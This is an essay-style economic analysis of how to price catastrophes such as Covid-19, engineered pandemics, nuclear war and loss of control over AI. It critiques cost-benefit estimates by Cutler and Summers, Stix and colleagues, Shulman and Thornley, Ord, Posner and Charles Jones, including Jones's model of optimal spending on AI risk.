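Cutler and Summers multiplied 625,000 expected deaths by a cautious VSL of $7 million to get $4.4 trillion. For lost GDP they used a forecast by the Congressional Budget Office, which their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* sets out year by year. Only $1.5 trillion of the forecast loss fell in 2020. Nearly two thirds fell after 2021, because the office expected a slow recovery, still incomplete in 2030. The actual loss was between a sixth and a third of the forecast, mainly because the economy recovered faster than the office expected.

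The total stayed about the same only because other losses turned out larger. The Institute for Progress expected 1.1 to 1.4 million deaths, about twice as many as Cutler and Summers had. It valued each lost year of healthy life at about $500,000, which works out to $3 million to $4.6 million a death because most victims were old. Silva, Goosby and Reid (2023), in *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America*, got a similar $3.6 million a death by adding the value of lives lost to the effect on national income growth.

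The mental-health figures are less reliable. Cutler and Summers valued a year of good health at $100,000 and assumed that anxiety or depression removes a fifth of that value. But their VSL of $7 million, divided by the 23.1 discounted years that the Department of Health and Human Services uses, implies about $303,000 a year. Using that value would triple the mental-health loss to $4.8 trillion. The Institute for Progress kept the $100,000 value but counted anxiety, depression and eating disorders as separate losses, even when one person had all three.

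The VSL already includes the victims' own income, but for Covid-19 the overlap with lost GDP is small. In the appendix's data, people under 65 account for about 21% of deaths, or 131,000 of the 625,000. If each had produced $90,000 a year for a decade, their output would total $118 billion before discounting, less than 2% of the $7.6 trillion in forecast lost GDP. Nearly all of that forecast loss came from survivors working and spending less.

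The overlap between the value placed on deaths and the value of lost output grows with the number of deaths. Suppose an epidemic kills 1% of Americans of all ages, or 3.4 million people. At $10 million per death, that loss is $34 trillion. Output also falls by 3% in the first year, or $900 billion. About a third of that fall occurs because there are 1% fewer people, and the $34 trillion already includes it, so the analyst should add only the other $600 billion.

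GDP might then stay 1% lower permanently, even if every survivor is as well off as before. An analyst who counted this as a permanent 1% loss would add another $10 trillion, mostly for output that the VSL already covers. Measuring the fall in output per survivor avoids most of this double counting. That measure leaves out any support the victims would have given to others, for example by paying taxes, but the analyst can add this separately.

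The benefit of a safeguard is the harm it would prevent, which may be only a small part of the estimated total. Cutler and Summers estimated that testing 100,000 people and tracing their contacts would cost about $6 million and avoid deaths and serious illness valued at $176 million. They compared the cost with the harm that testing would prevent, not with their $16 trillion estimate of the total harm.

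### Prices for AI catastrophes

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sought a threshold to separate minor incidents from those in which a loss of control over an AI system would threaten a whole country. They took it from a 2011 assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident rather than an attack, cost almost four times the inflation-adjusted amount.

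The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest available figure, so damage to a power grid by an AI system could qualify as a national-level event in the original assessment and still fall below their threshold.

They then searched 130 works for descriptions of lost control and found 12 that were concrete enough to price. Four of these show how much depends on the method:

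| Scenario | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts in the United States and European Union | 5–15% of electricity undelivered for three months, at $10–15 a kilowatt-hour | $2.26 trillion |
| AI security software paralyses American infrastructure | Damage from hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| Decades of economic dislocation | A 15% fall in world GDP, as in 1929–1932 | $16.7 trillion |
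| Engineered pandemic | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 a death | $120 trillion |

The blackout estimate is the most reliable. It ranges from $0.82 trillion, which the report misprints as $0.82 billion, to $3.69 trillion. The two economies together produce around $50 trillion a year, so 5% to 15% of three months' output is $0.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion, and both ends of that range are within a factor of two of the estimate's. But the value used for lost electricity comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours and may not hold for three months.

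The hurricane comparison is weaker. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87% of the island's yearly output, and Stix and colleagues applied that percentage to the American economy. Much of a hurricane's damage is to buildings and power lines. Software that locks operators out of their own systems would leave these intact, so the loss would be mainly lost production.

They counted the economic dislocation as a 15% fall in output for one year, although the scenario lasts for decades. They call this extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the loss at a 3% discount rate would be about $248 trillion, 15 times their figure.

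The pandemic estimate is also far too low for a cost-benefit test. Its figure of $50,000 per death comes from Richard Posner's 2004 work on catastrophes and is one twentieth of the OECD's average VSL for low- and middle-income countries. It is also less than the value of lost production, since world output per head is about $14,000 a year, or about $207,000 over 20 years when discounted at 3%.

Stix and colleagues only needed to sort scenarios by rough size, and the losses from a pandemic that kills 2 billion people exceed $1.4 billion at any plausible value of a life. But an agency that used their figures to set a budget would spend too little.

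Regular accidents, rather than single disasters, may be the main source of loss. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson, a researcher at the think tank RAND, considers a future in which AI accidents happen regularly but none is a catastrophe by itself. AI brings large benefits in all four of his scenarios, but the damage grows from one to the next, so the net result goes from a large benefit to a small benefit, then a small cost, then a large cost. Accidents in the mildest scenario are small and mostly stay within one firm, while those in the worst spread across borders and hit the same victims repeatedly.

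Jackson gives no dollar figures, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that if recurring accidents cost the United States 1% of its output every year, the present value of the loss would be $10 trillion, the same as for a permanent 1% loss.

He also argues that a country that adopts advanced AI late can overtake the leader if it suffers slightly less damage. If AI brings the leader $100 billion of benefits and $98 billion of damage a year, the leader gains $2 billion a year. A rival that starts ten years later, with the same benefits and 5% less damage, gains $6.9 billion a year and catches up in total gains about four years after it starts. The rival catches up this quickly only because benefits and damage nearly cancel out. If the damage were $20 billion, the rival would need about 800 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest for his two middle scenarios.

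All these estimates begin with an event somebody has already imagined. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the greater difficulty with advanced AI is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Analysts who rely on past events assign zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet.

They borrow their remedy from insurance. The American government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium, and the instructions specify the amount of caesium, the wind and the area affected. Although no such attack has happened, an insurer can check which of its policies cover buildings and workers in that area.

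Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write similar scenarios for AI, and that underwriters, the people who price insurance, should independently estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. The groups would repeat the process as new dangers came to mind. The simplest version of the underwriters' model adds up the losses Z from however many events, N(t), occur by time t:

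X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t)

If the number of events doesn't depend on their size, the expected loss is the expected number of events times the average loss per event. A scenario that would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $500 billion therefore has an expected cost of $2.5 billion a year.

The groups should be kept separate because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Writing out each step can reveal where an attack would fail, so the process may lower estimates as well as raise them. It is still a proposal, and its probabilities would still be judgements. Underwriters would also have to look beyond what insurers pay, which is their usual concern. Under the instructions for the Atlanta exercise, they count only medical expenses for the workers affected, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would have to include every death and the uninsured lost output.

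## Cost-benefit calculations that count only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. Carl Shulman is a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley is a philosopher from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They rely only on standard inputs to regulatory analysis: a change in probability, a death toll, an official value of a statistical life (VSL) and a discount rate.

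### The $400 billion package

They propose a ten-year package against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, with these costs:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defence in the 2023 federal budget request, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that checks water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
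| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion. In their judgement, the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

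0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected deaths avoided

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The calculation uses cautious inputs. Its $7 million VSL was the lowest in the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, and its 7% discount rate is the higher of the two official rates. It also assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives ten years later.

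Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculation includes some Americans who are not born yet. Shulman and Thornley estimate that people already alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. The benefit to people already alive is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The less cautious version uses 0.5 points, which they think is a better estimate of what the package would achieve. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, just over 20 times the cost. This again includes Americans who are not yet born. Counting only the 80% of the benefit that goes to those already born lowers the ratio to about 16.

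They also try a measure from medicine, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. American researchers often use $50,000 per QALY as the most a treatment should cost, a figure that became popular in the mid-1990s. Updating it for inflation and economic growth gives more than $100,000. Americans would together have about 14.6 billion years of life left at the time of the catastrophe, so the package would save an expected 8.1 million years (0.001 × 5/9 × 14.6 billion). Valued at $100,000 each and discounted at 7%, those years are worth $412 billion.

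That is barely more than the rounded cost of $400 billion, and the package fails against that cost if the analyst counts only people alive today. Their 80% share of the benefit is about $330 billion, which covers only the itemised cost of $319.6 billion. At $50,000 per QALY the package fails either way, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would pass. Even $100,000 per QALY is low by the standards of safety regulation. The Department of Health and Human Services' VSL implies about $346,000 for each undiscounted year of life, which would raise the benefit to $1.4 trillion.

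### How solid the inputs are

The VSL and the discount rate are the least doubtful inputs. At the health department's current low estimate of the VSL, $6.6 million, the benefit is still $609 billion. The timing assumption makes the result more conservative than necessary. If costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would reduce them by the same proportion, and the ratio of benefits to costs would be 3.2 instead of 1.6.

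The cut of 0.1 percentage points is much harder to defend. To support it, Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. This explains what the number means but provides no evidence for it. A sceptic could just as easily say one in 10,000, and the package would then return $65 billion for its $400 billion cost.

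A better check is to compare the cut with the total risk. For this they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these dangers are independent, the combined risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% a decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the ten-year figure, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter.

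The total risk limits how large the cut can be, even though the benefit formula doesn't use it. About 94% of the itemised money goes to pandemics, which account for only 0.3 of the 1.85 points. Even if that money removed the whole danger of an engineered pandemic, the $20 billion for nuclear war and AI would still have to cut another 0.2 points to reach 0.5. Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers, so the true figure for global catastrophes should be higher. Still, the package would have to be very effective to achieve the 0.5-point cut on which the ratio of 20 depends.

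The pandemic measures can also be justified by the risk of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19. Shulman and Thornley point out that one happens about once a century, a yearly risk of 1%. Cutler and Summers put the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures would cost. The Institute for Progress's later range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion would put the benefit between $20 billion and $44 billion a year. This argument is at least based on an event that has happened, and there is no similar event on which to base one for AI.

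The estimates for AI are also old. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe. The other figures Shulman and Thornley cite are researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of more than 10% before 2070 and the 5% median from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period might be more than a decade away, which would make this decade's risk lower than average. Rapid progress since 2022 has weakened that reason for optimism. If human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, not a hundred, Ord's 20% would imply a 10% risk from this decade's systems, compared with about 1% if his 10% is spread evenly over the century.

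A more serious problem is that an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Ord's 10% covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the survey asked about extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". If AI systems took power and left most people alive, that would count under both definitions, but the VSL would not measure the loss. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10% as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although Shulman expects less starvation afterwards than the estimate they cite does.

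### The AI part alone

Shulman and Thornley do not value the AI measures separately, but anyone can do so from their cautious assumptions. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of spending breaks even at a cut of

0.1 × (10 ÷ 646) = 0.0015 percentage points

or about 1 in 65,000. If only Americans alive today count, the figure is about 1 in 52,000. The same method gives a break-even point for each part of the package, which can then be compared with Ord's estimates:

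| Part of the package | Cost | Break-even cut, in percentage points | Risk this decade, from Ord's estimates | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $299.6 billion | 0.046 | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.0015 | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 0.0015 | 1.05% | 0.15% |

The AI programme would have to remove only about 1/700 of the danger, a hundredth of the share that the pandemic programme would have to remove. Its first projects might well be good ones, since little money was going to this work. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020, so $1 billion a year from the American government would have been at least 20 times that.

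The programme could still fail to meet this threshold, low as it is, because researchers might find nothing useful or developers might ignore what they found. The $10 billion covers only research and governance, not what developers would spend to comply with new rules or what people alive today would lose if those rules delayed AI's benefits.

### Estimates from a forecasting tournament

The last column of the table depends heavily on whose risk estimates are used. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which more than 200 people made forecasts about catastrophes, defined as events that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Some forecasters were experts in the dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on ordinary questions.

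The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the experts put it at 0.35%. If the superforecasters were right, a cut of 0.0015 percentage points by that date would remove at least 15% of the risk, which is no longer an easy target for a $10 billion programme. Both groups gave much higher estimates for 2050, with the superforecasters at 0.73% and the experts at 5%.

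*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' numbers, with a VSL of $7 million and a 3% discount rate:

| Danger | Probability by 2050 | Value to the United States of removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.73% | $8.4 billion |
| Nuclear war | 1.83% | $21 billion |
| All catastrophes | 3.85% | $44.2 billion |

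Here 1% means a hundredth of the existing risk, so the risk from AI would fall from 0.73% to about 0.723%. That would avoid about 2,700 expected American deaths, worth $19 billion in 2050, or $8.4 billion when discounted to 2022. Using the experts' risk estimate of 5% raises the 2022 value to about $58 billion. Using the superforecasters' 0.73% with a 7% discount rate lowers it to about $2.9 billion.

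These values are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that every catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the smallest toll that qualifies. As a result, for 2100, removing 1% of the risk of extinction from AI is worth $10.5 billion, while removing 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth only $5.9 billion, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe. Counting extinctions at their full death toll would raise the 2050 figure for catastrophes from $8.4 billion to about $11.5 billion.

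The author calls the analysis unsophisticated and had not checked the workings. The author was also not speaking for the institute. Spread over 28 years, the $8.4 billion comes to about $300 million a year, several times what Ord thought the world was spending in 2020. The comparison shows only that a programme of that size would be worthwhile if it removed 1% of the risk. The author notes that nobody knows how much risk existing spending removes.

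### Ord's objections to the package

Shulman and Thornley posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, and Ord, whose estimates they had used, replied at length. He liked the idea of applying cost-benefit analysis to these dangers but thought it would justify a smaller package than theirs.

His main reason was that a government can buy the package in parts, and each part has to pass a cost-benefit test. On the cautious assumptions, each dollar buys $1.60 of benefit on average, so the least effective dollars may buy less than $1. If the most effective half of the package delivers 80% of the reduction in risk, that half is worth $517 billion and the other half is worth $129 billion. Each half costs $200 billion, so an official should reject the less effective one.

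Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with this, but replied that the assumptions were very cautious and that every measure might plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. He also wrote a new paragraph for the paper with a less cautious estimate. If the whole package is worth $8.05 trillion, even the weaker half in the example is worth $1.6 trillion, but this answer to Ord depends on the 0.5-point cut. On the cautious assumptions, Ord's objection is strongest against the pandemic measures, which are expensive, and weakest against the AI measures.

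Ord also pointed out that the argument works badly outside the United States. Britain has a fifth as many people and, he thought, a VSL about a fifth as high, at £2 million, so he estimated that the package would fail there by a factor of 25 or so. This overstates the gap somewhat, because £2 million was then about $2.5 million, which is a fifth of the $11.8 million VSL but more than a third of the $7 million used in the cautious calculation. The British benefit comes to about $47 billion, and the package costs between eight and nine times as much, so Britain could not justify paying for it alone. A $10 billion AI programme would be easier to justify, since it would break even for Britain if it cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 4,700.

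Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. Thornley was more hopeful because of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. According to legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis showed that the United States would gain by acting alone, and would gain more if others joined.

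Ord and Thornley came closest to agreeing about the use of speculative estimates. Ord said that officials usually disapprove of letting such estimates drive a large spending decision. Thornley accepted that this was a major problem, but added that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but nobody has a track record against which to check this estimate for bias.

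### Posner's earlier calculations

Richard Posner had avoided estimating what a safeguard would achieve. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which Shulman and Thornley cite as a precedent, he worked backwards from what governments were already spending:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss if the disaster happens

If the real probability is much higher than the implied one, the government should spend more. Posner called this "inverse cost-benefit analysis".

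*The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews Posner's book and goes through its examples. Spending on asteroids was about $4 million a year. Posner valued an impact that killed everyone at $600 trillion, by doubling the 6 billion deaths to allow for future people who would never live and valuing each at $50,000. Dividing the spending by that loss gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 150 million. This is not far from the estimated frequency of once every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looked about right. A smaller asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people. Posner valued those deaths at $2 million each, or $3 quadrillion in total, which gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 750 million. The real probability was about 1 in 250,000, so the spending was far too low.

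The estimated cost of the smaller disaster is five times that of human extinction because Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million, reasoning that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Stix and colleagues applied the resulting value of $50,000 per life to an engineered pandemic, although Posner meant it only for the rarest dangers. Without the cut, and without the doubling for future people, the extinction of 6 billion people at $2 million each would cost $12 quadrillion. At that cost, spending on the asteroid danger would also have been too low.

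Posner applied the method to bioterrorism in a talk that Reason magazine reported. A plague that killed 100 million Americans would cost $700 trillion at $7 million a life, and Posner added $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implies that the yearly probability of one is 1 in 500,000.

Parson's more important criticism anticipates Ord's. Posner compared total spending with the total loss, but the right budget depends on what additional spending achieves. Suppose the probability P falls as spending E rises, according to P = kE^(−a), and the disaster would cost L. The best budget makes E + PL as small as possible, which requires

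akE^(−a−1) × L = 1, and therefore E ÷ L = aP

Posner's rule is correct only when a is 1, so that 1% more spending lowers the probability by about 1%. If a is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of what his rule gives using the value of P at that budget. If spending can't reduce the danger at all, the best budget is zero, regardless of how much harm the disaster would do.

Shulman and Thornley avoid this error by naming specific measures and estimating their effect, but their result then depends on the 0.1 points. They also follow a rule from Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, that analysts should compare the annual costs of protection with annual expected losses, not total expected losses. They compare ten years of spending with ten years of risk.

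Posner barely discussed AI in his analysis. He dismissed the danger from superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advances. In Shulman and Thornley's figures, AI is the largest of the three dangers.

### The case for leaving out future generations

Not all economists follow Posner in using ordinary discount rates and focusing on present-day victims. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives every generation equal weight, uses a discount rate of zero in its main model, and considers a time horizon on the scale of a million years.

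Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculations for two reasons, though both care about the distant future. First, many people reject the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Second, a government that accepted this premise would have to do too much. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these policies. Voters would remove any government that tried. Cost-benefit analysis avoids such extreme policies because it is based largely on what citizens are willing to pay.

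They argue that counting only people alive today would sacrifice little safety. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research, also save lives soon, so they would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending beyond that point would achieve less and less, partly because safeguards overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first probability, which lowers the total to 0.5%. A monitoring network that halves the second probability would remove 0.5 percentage points on its own, but only 0.25 once the research is safer. The parts of their own package overlap too, so together they will reduce risk by less than the sum of their separate effects.

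Refuges are the main exception. A bunker that let a few thousand people survive and rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today, so it would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley propose funding refuges based on citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would give up for moral causes. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The Justice Department set a precedent when its analysis of a disability rule considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

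Ord disagreed with much of this. He argued that many moral traditions treat extinction as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice, and that someone who values future people equally can still accept limits on what a government may impose on present people. He proposed only that the world raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of output, and perhaps eventually to 1%. He also objected to calling more ambitious policies "democratically unacceptable", because voters elect representatives partly to act on ideals and some of the most admired leaders acted before the public was ready.

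Thornley replied that their target was one well-known argument based on the enormous number of possible future people, not anyone in particular. Other arguments might avoid its extreme conclusions, but they don't give an official a way to work out how much risk a measure must remove for each $1 billion it costs. This is the strongest point in favour of the narrower calculation. Ord's 1% is a reasonable ambition, but it does not help an agency choose between two projects. The two sides were closer on tactics, since Thornley did not object to using concern for future generations to win support for measures that pass the narrower test.

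In the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh shares Ord's concern for future people but agrees that large spending is justified even if they are given no weight. He cites Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, and a newer survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimates for extinction or similar disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. He bases the size of the budget on Charles Jones's models, which give no weight to future generations. Some versions support spending 1% of GDP a year, and the main one supports more than 8%. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs $40 billion a year, of which $1 billion is for AI.

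Leigh argues that governments spend so little because each one pays the full cost of its own precautions while every country shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The American calculation illustrates how much of the benefit is shared. A cut of 0.1 points would avoid at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, and the $646 billion figure covers fewer than 4% of them.

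## Economic models of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

A cost-benefit test shows whether a proposed package is worth its cost, but not how large the package should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose models Leigh cited, estimates the best amount to spend. The main version of his model gives an average of 8.1% of GDP a year, but that average rests on a mismatch of units. Correcting the mismatch removes most of the recommended spending unless the risk is well above 1% or money reduces the risk more effectively than Jones assumes.

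### Two rough checks

Jones begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or so is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

His other check uses a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP per head. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so people should pay no more than this.

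The two checks agree less well than they seem to. Four percent of GDP was a one-time cost of about $3,400 per person. If it prevented an additional 0.3% risk of death, it cost $1.1 million per life saved, a ninth of the VSL. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk over 20 years would be worth about $570 a year, not $5,000.

Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%.

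### The model

In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. A single existential danger arrives after T years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption before the danger arrives, δ(x) is the probability that everyone dies, V is the utility of the rest of life if people survive, and β discounts V by 1% a year. Jones uses the utility function from the earlier discussion of large risks, a constant minus 1/c, so relative risk aversion is 2.

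Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly. Jones sets α through a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate:

α = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

In his baseline, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it, leaving 0.5%. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains, so the first lowers the total risk to 0.75% and the second lowers it to 0.625%.

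Spending is at its best level when one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it would buy:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

If income is 1 and v is the discounted value of the remaining life, measured in years of consumption, this condition becomes

e^(αx) = αφδ₀v(1 − x)²

An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Jones lowers this to 135 because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after a decade, and discounting reduces it to 122. With T at 10, α is 6.93, and the condition is

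e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − x)² = 4.23(1 − x)²

Both sides equal about 3 when x is 0.158. Optimal spending in the model is therefore 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

### Jones's results

Jones changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
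| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
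| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds a future population as large as today's and values each of those lives twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Jones regards this as a modest amount of altruism.

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Every value within a range was equally likely. He repeated the exercise with a future generation included, and again with risks of up to 10%:

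| Simulations | Average best spending | Runs where zero is best | Runs where at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| People alive today only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Jones finds, for example, that changing the baseline's assumed initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best amount of spending to zero.

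These figures haven't changed since the first drafts, but the wording has become more cautious. In the January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal" on the basis of a short calculation. In the March version, Jones wrote only that it "could be optimal" and added the remaining risks shown above. The abstract of the published chapter extends the period of danger from the next decade to the next "decade or two".

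Jones's preferred minimum has varied more. In his August 2025 slides, he described a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. In his January 2026 interview with Gilson, he gave a figure of at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Ten years of safety for one year's cost

The baseline recommendation fails an ordinary cost-benefit test using Jones's own inputs. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. It lowers their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life.

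The error comes from the length of the period. The model credits safety with T years of spending, which is why T appears in α. But it measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it charges people for only one of those years. To charge for all ten, the right-hand side has to be divided by 10:

e^(6.93x) = 0.423(1 − x)²

The left-hand side is never below 1 and the right-hand side is never above 0.423, so even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction reduces every row of the first table to zero except the last, which falls from 29.5% to 4.9%. In the main set of simulations, the share of runs in which spending nothing is best rises from a third to roughly 85%.

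Large spending becomes worthwhile again at higher risks. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model rises above zero once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers, it is 8.3% of GDP a year. Valuing a life at more than about $24 million would also justify some spending, and Jones expects AI to make later life more valuable if it raises incomes.

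Jones told Gilson that even a 1% probability would justify action on a large economic scale. His model supports that claim only if spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes.

### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk from AI. Jones chose a ξ of 0.5 as a midpoint, and his simulations use a wide range because the true value is unknown. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper as "admirably bold" but put question marks beside this input.

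The marks stand beside Jones's short calculation, which follows the rule that Parson's criticism of Posner led to:

best spending per person = elasticity × risk × value of a life = 0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000

The elasticity of 0.01 means that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Jones calls this value plausible but offers no data for it. In the cases he solves with the full model, the elasticity ranges from 0.058 to 0.70. He gets his 1.8% of GDP by treating the $1,000 as a yearly amount, but the formula gives the total for the whole period. Spread over ten years, that total is $34 billion a year for the United States.

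Reasonable guesses about how much a given sum would reduce risk can differ widely. Shulman and Thornley assumed that $400 billion would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the same sum lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth as much. Part of the gap comes from the shape of his curve, on which the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the hundredth billion does. If the best projects are funded first, Jones's model is too pessimistic about small programmes.

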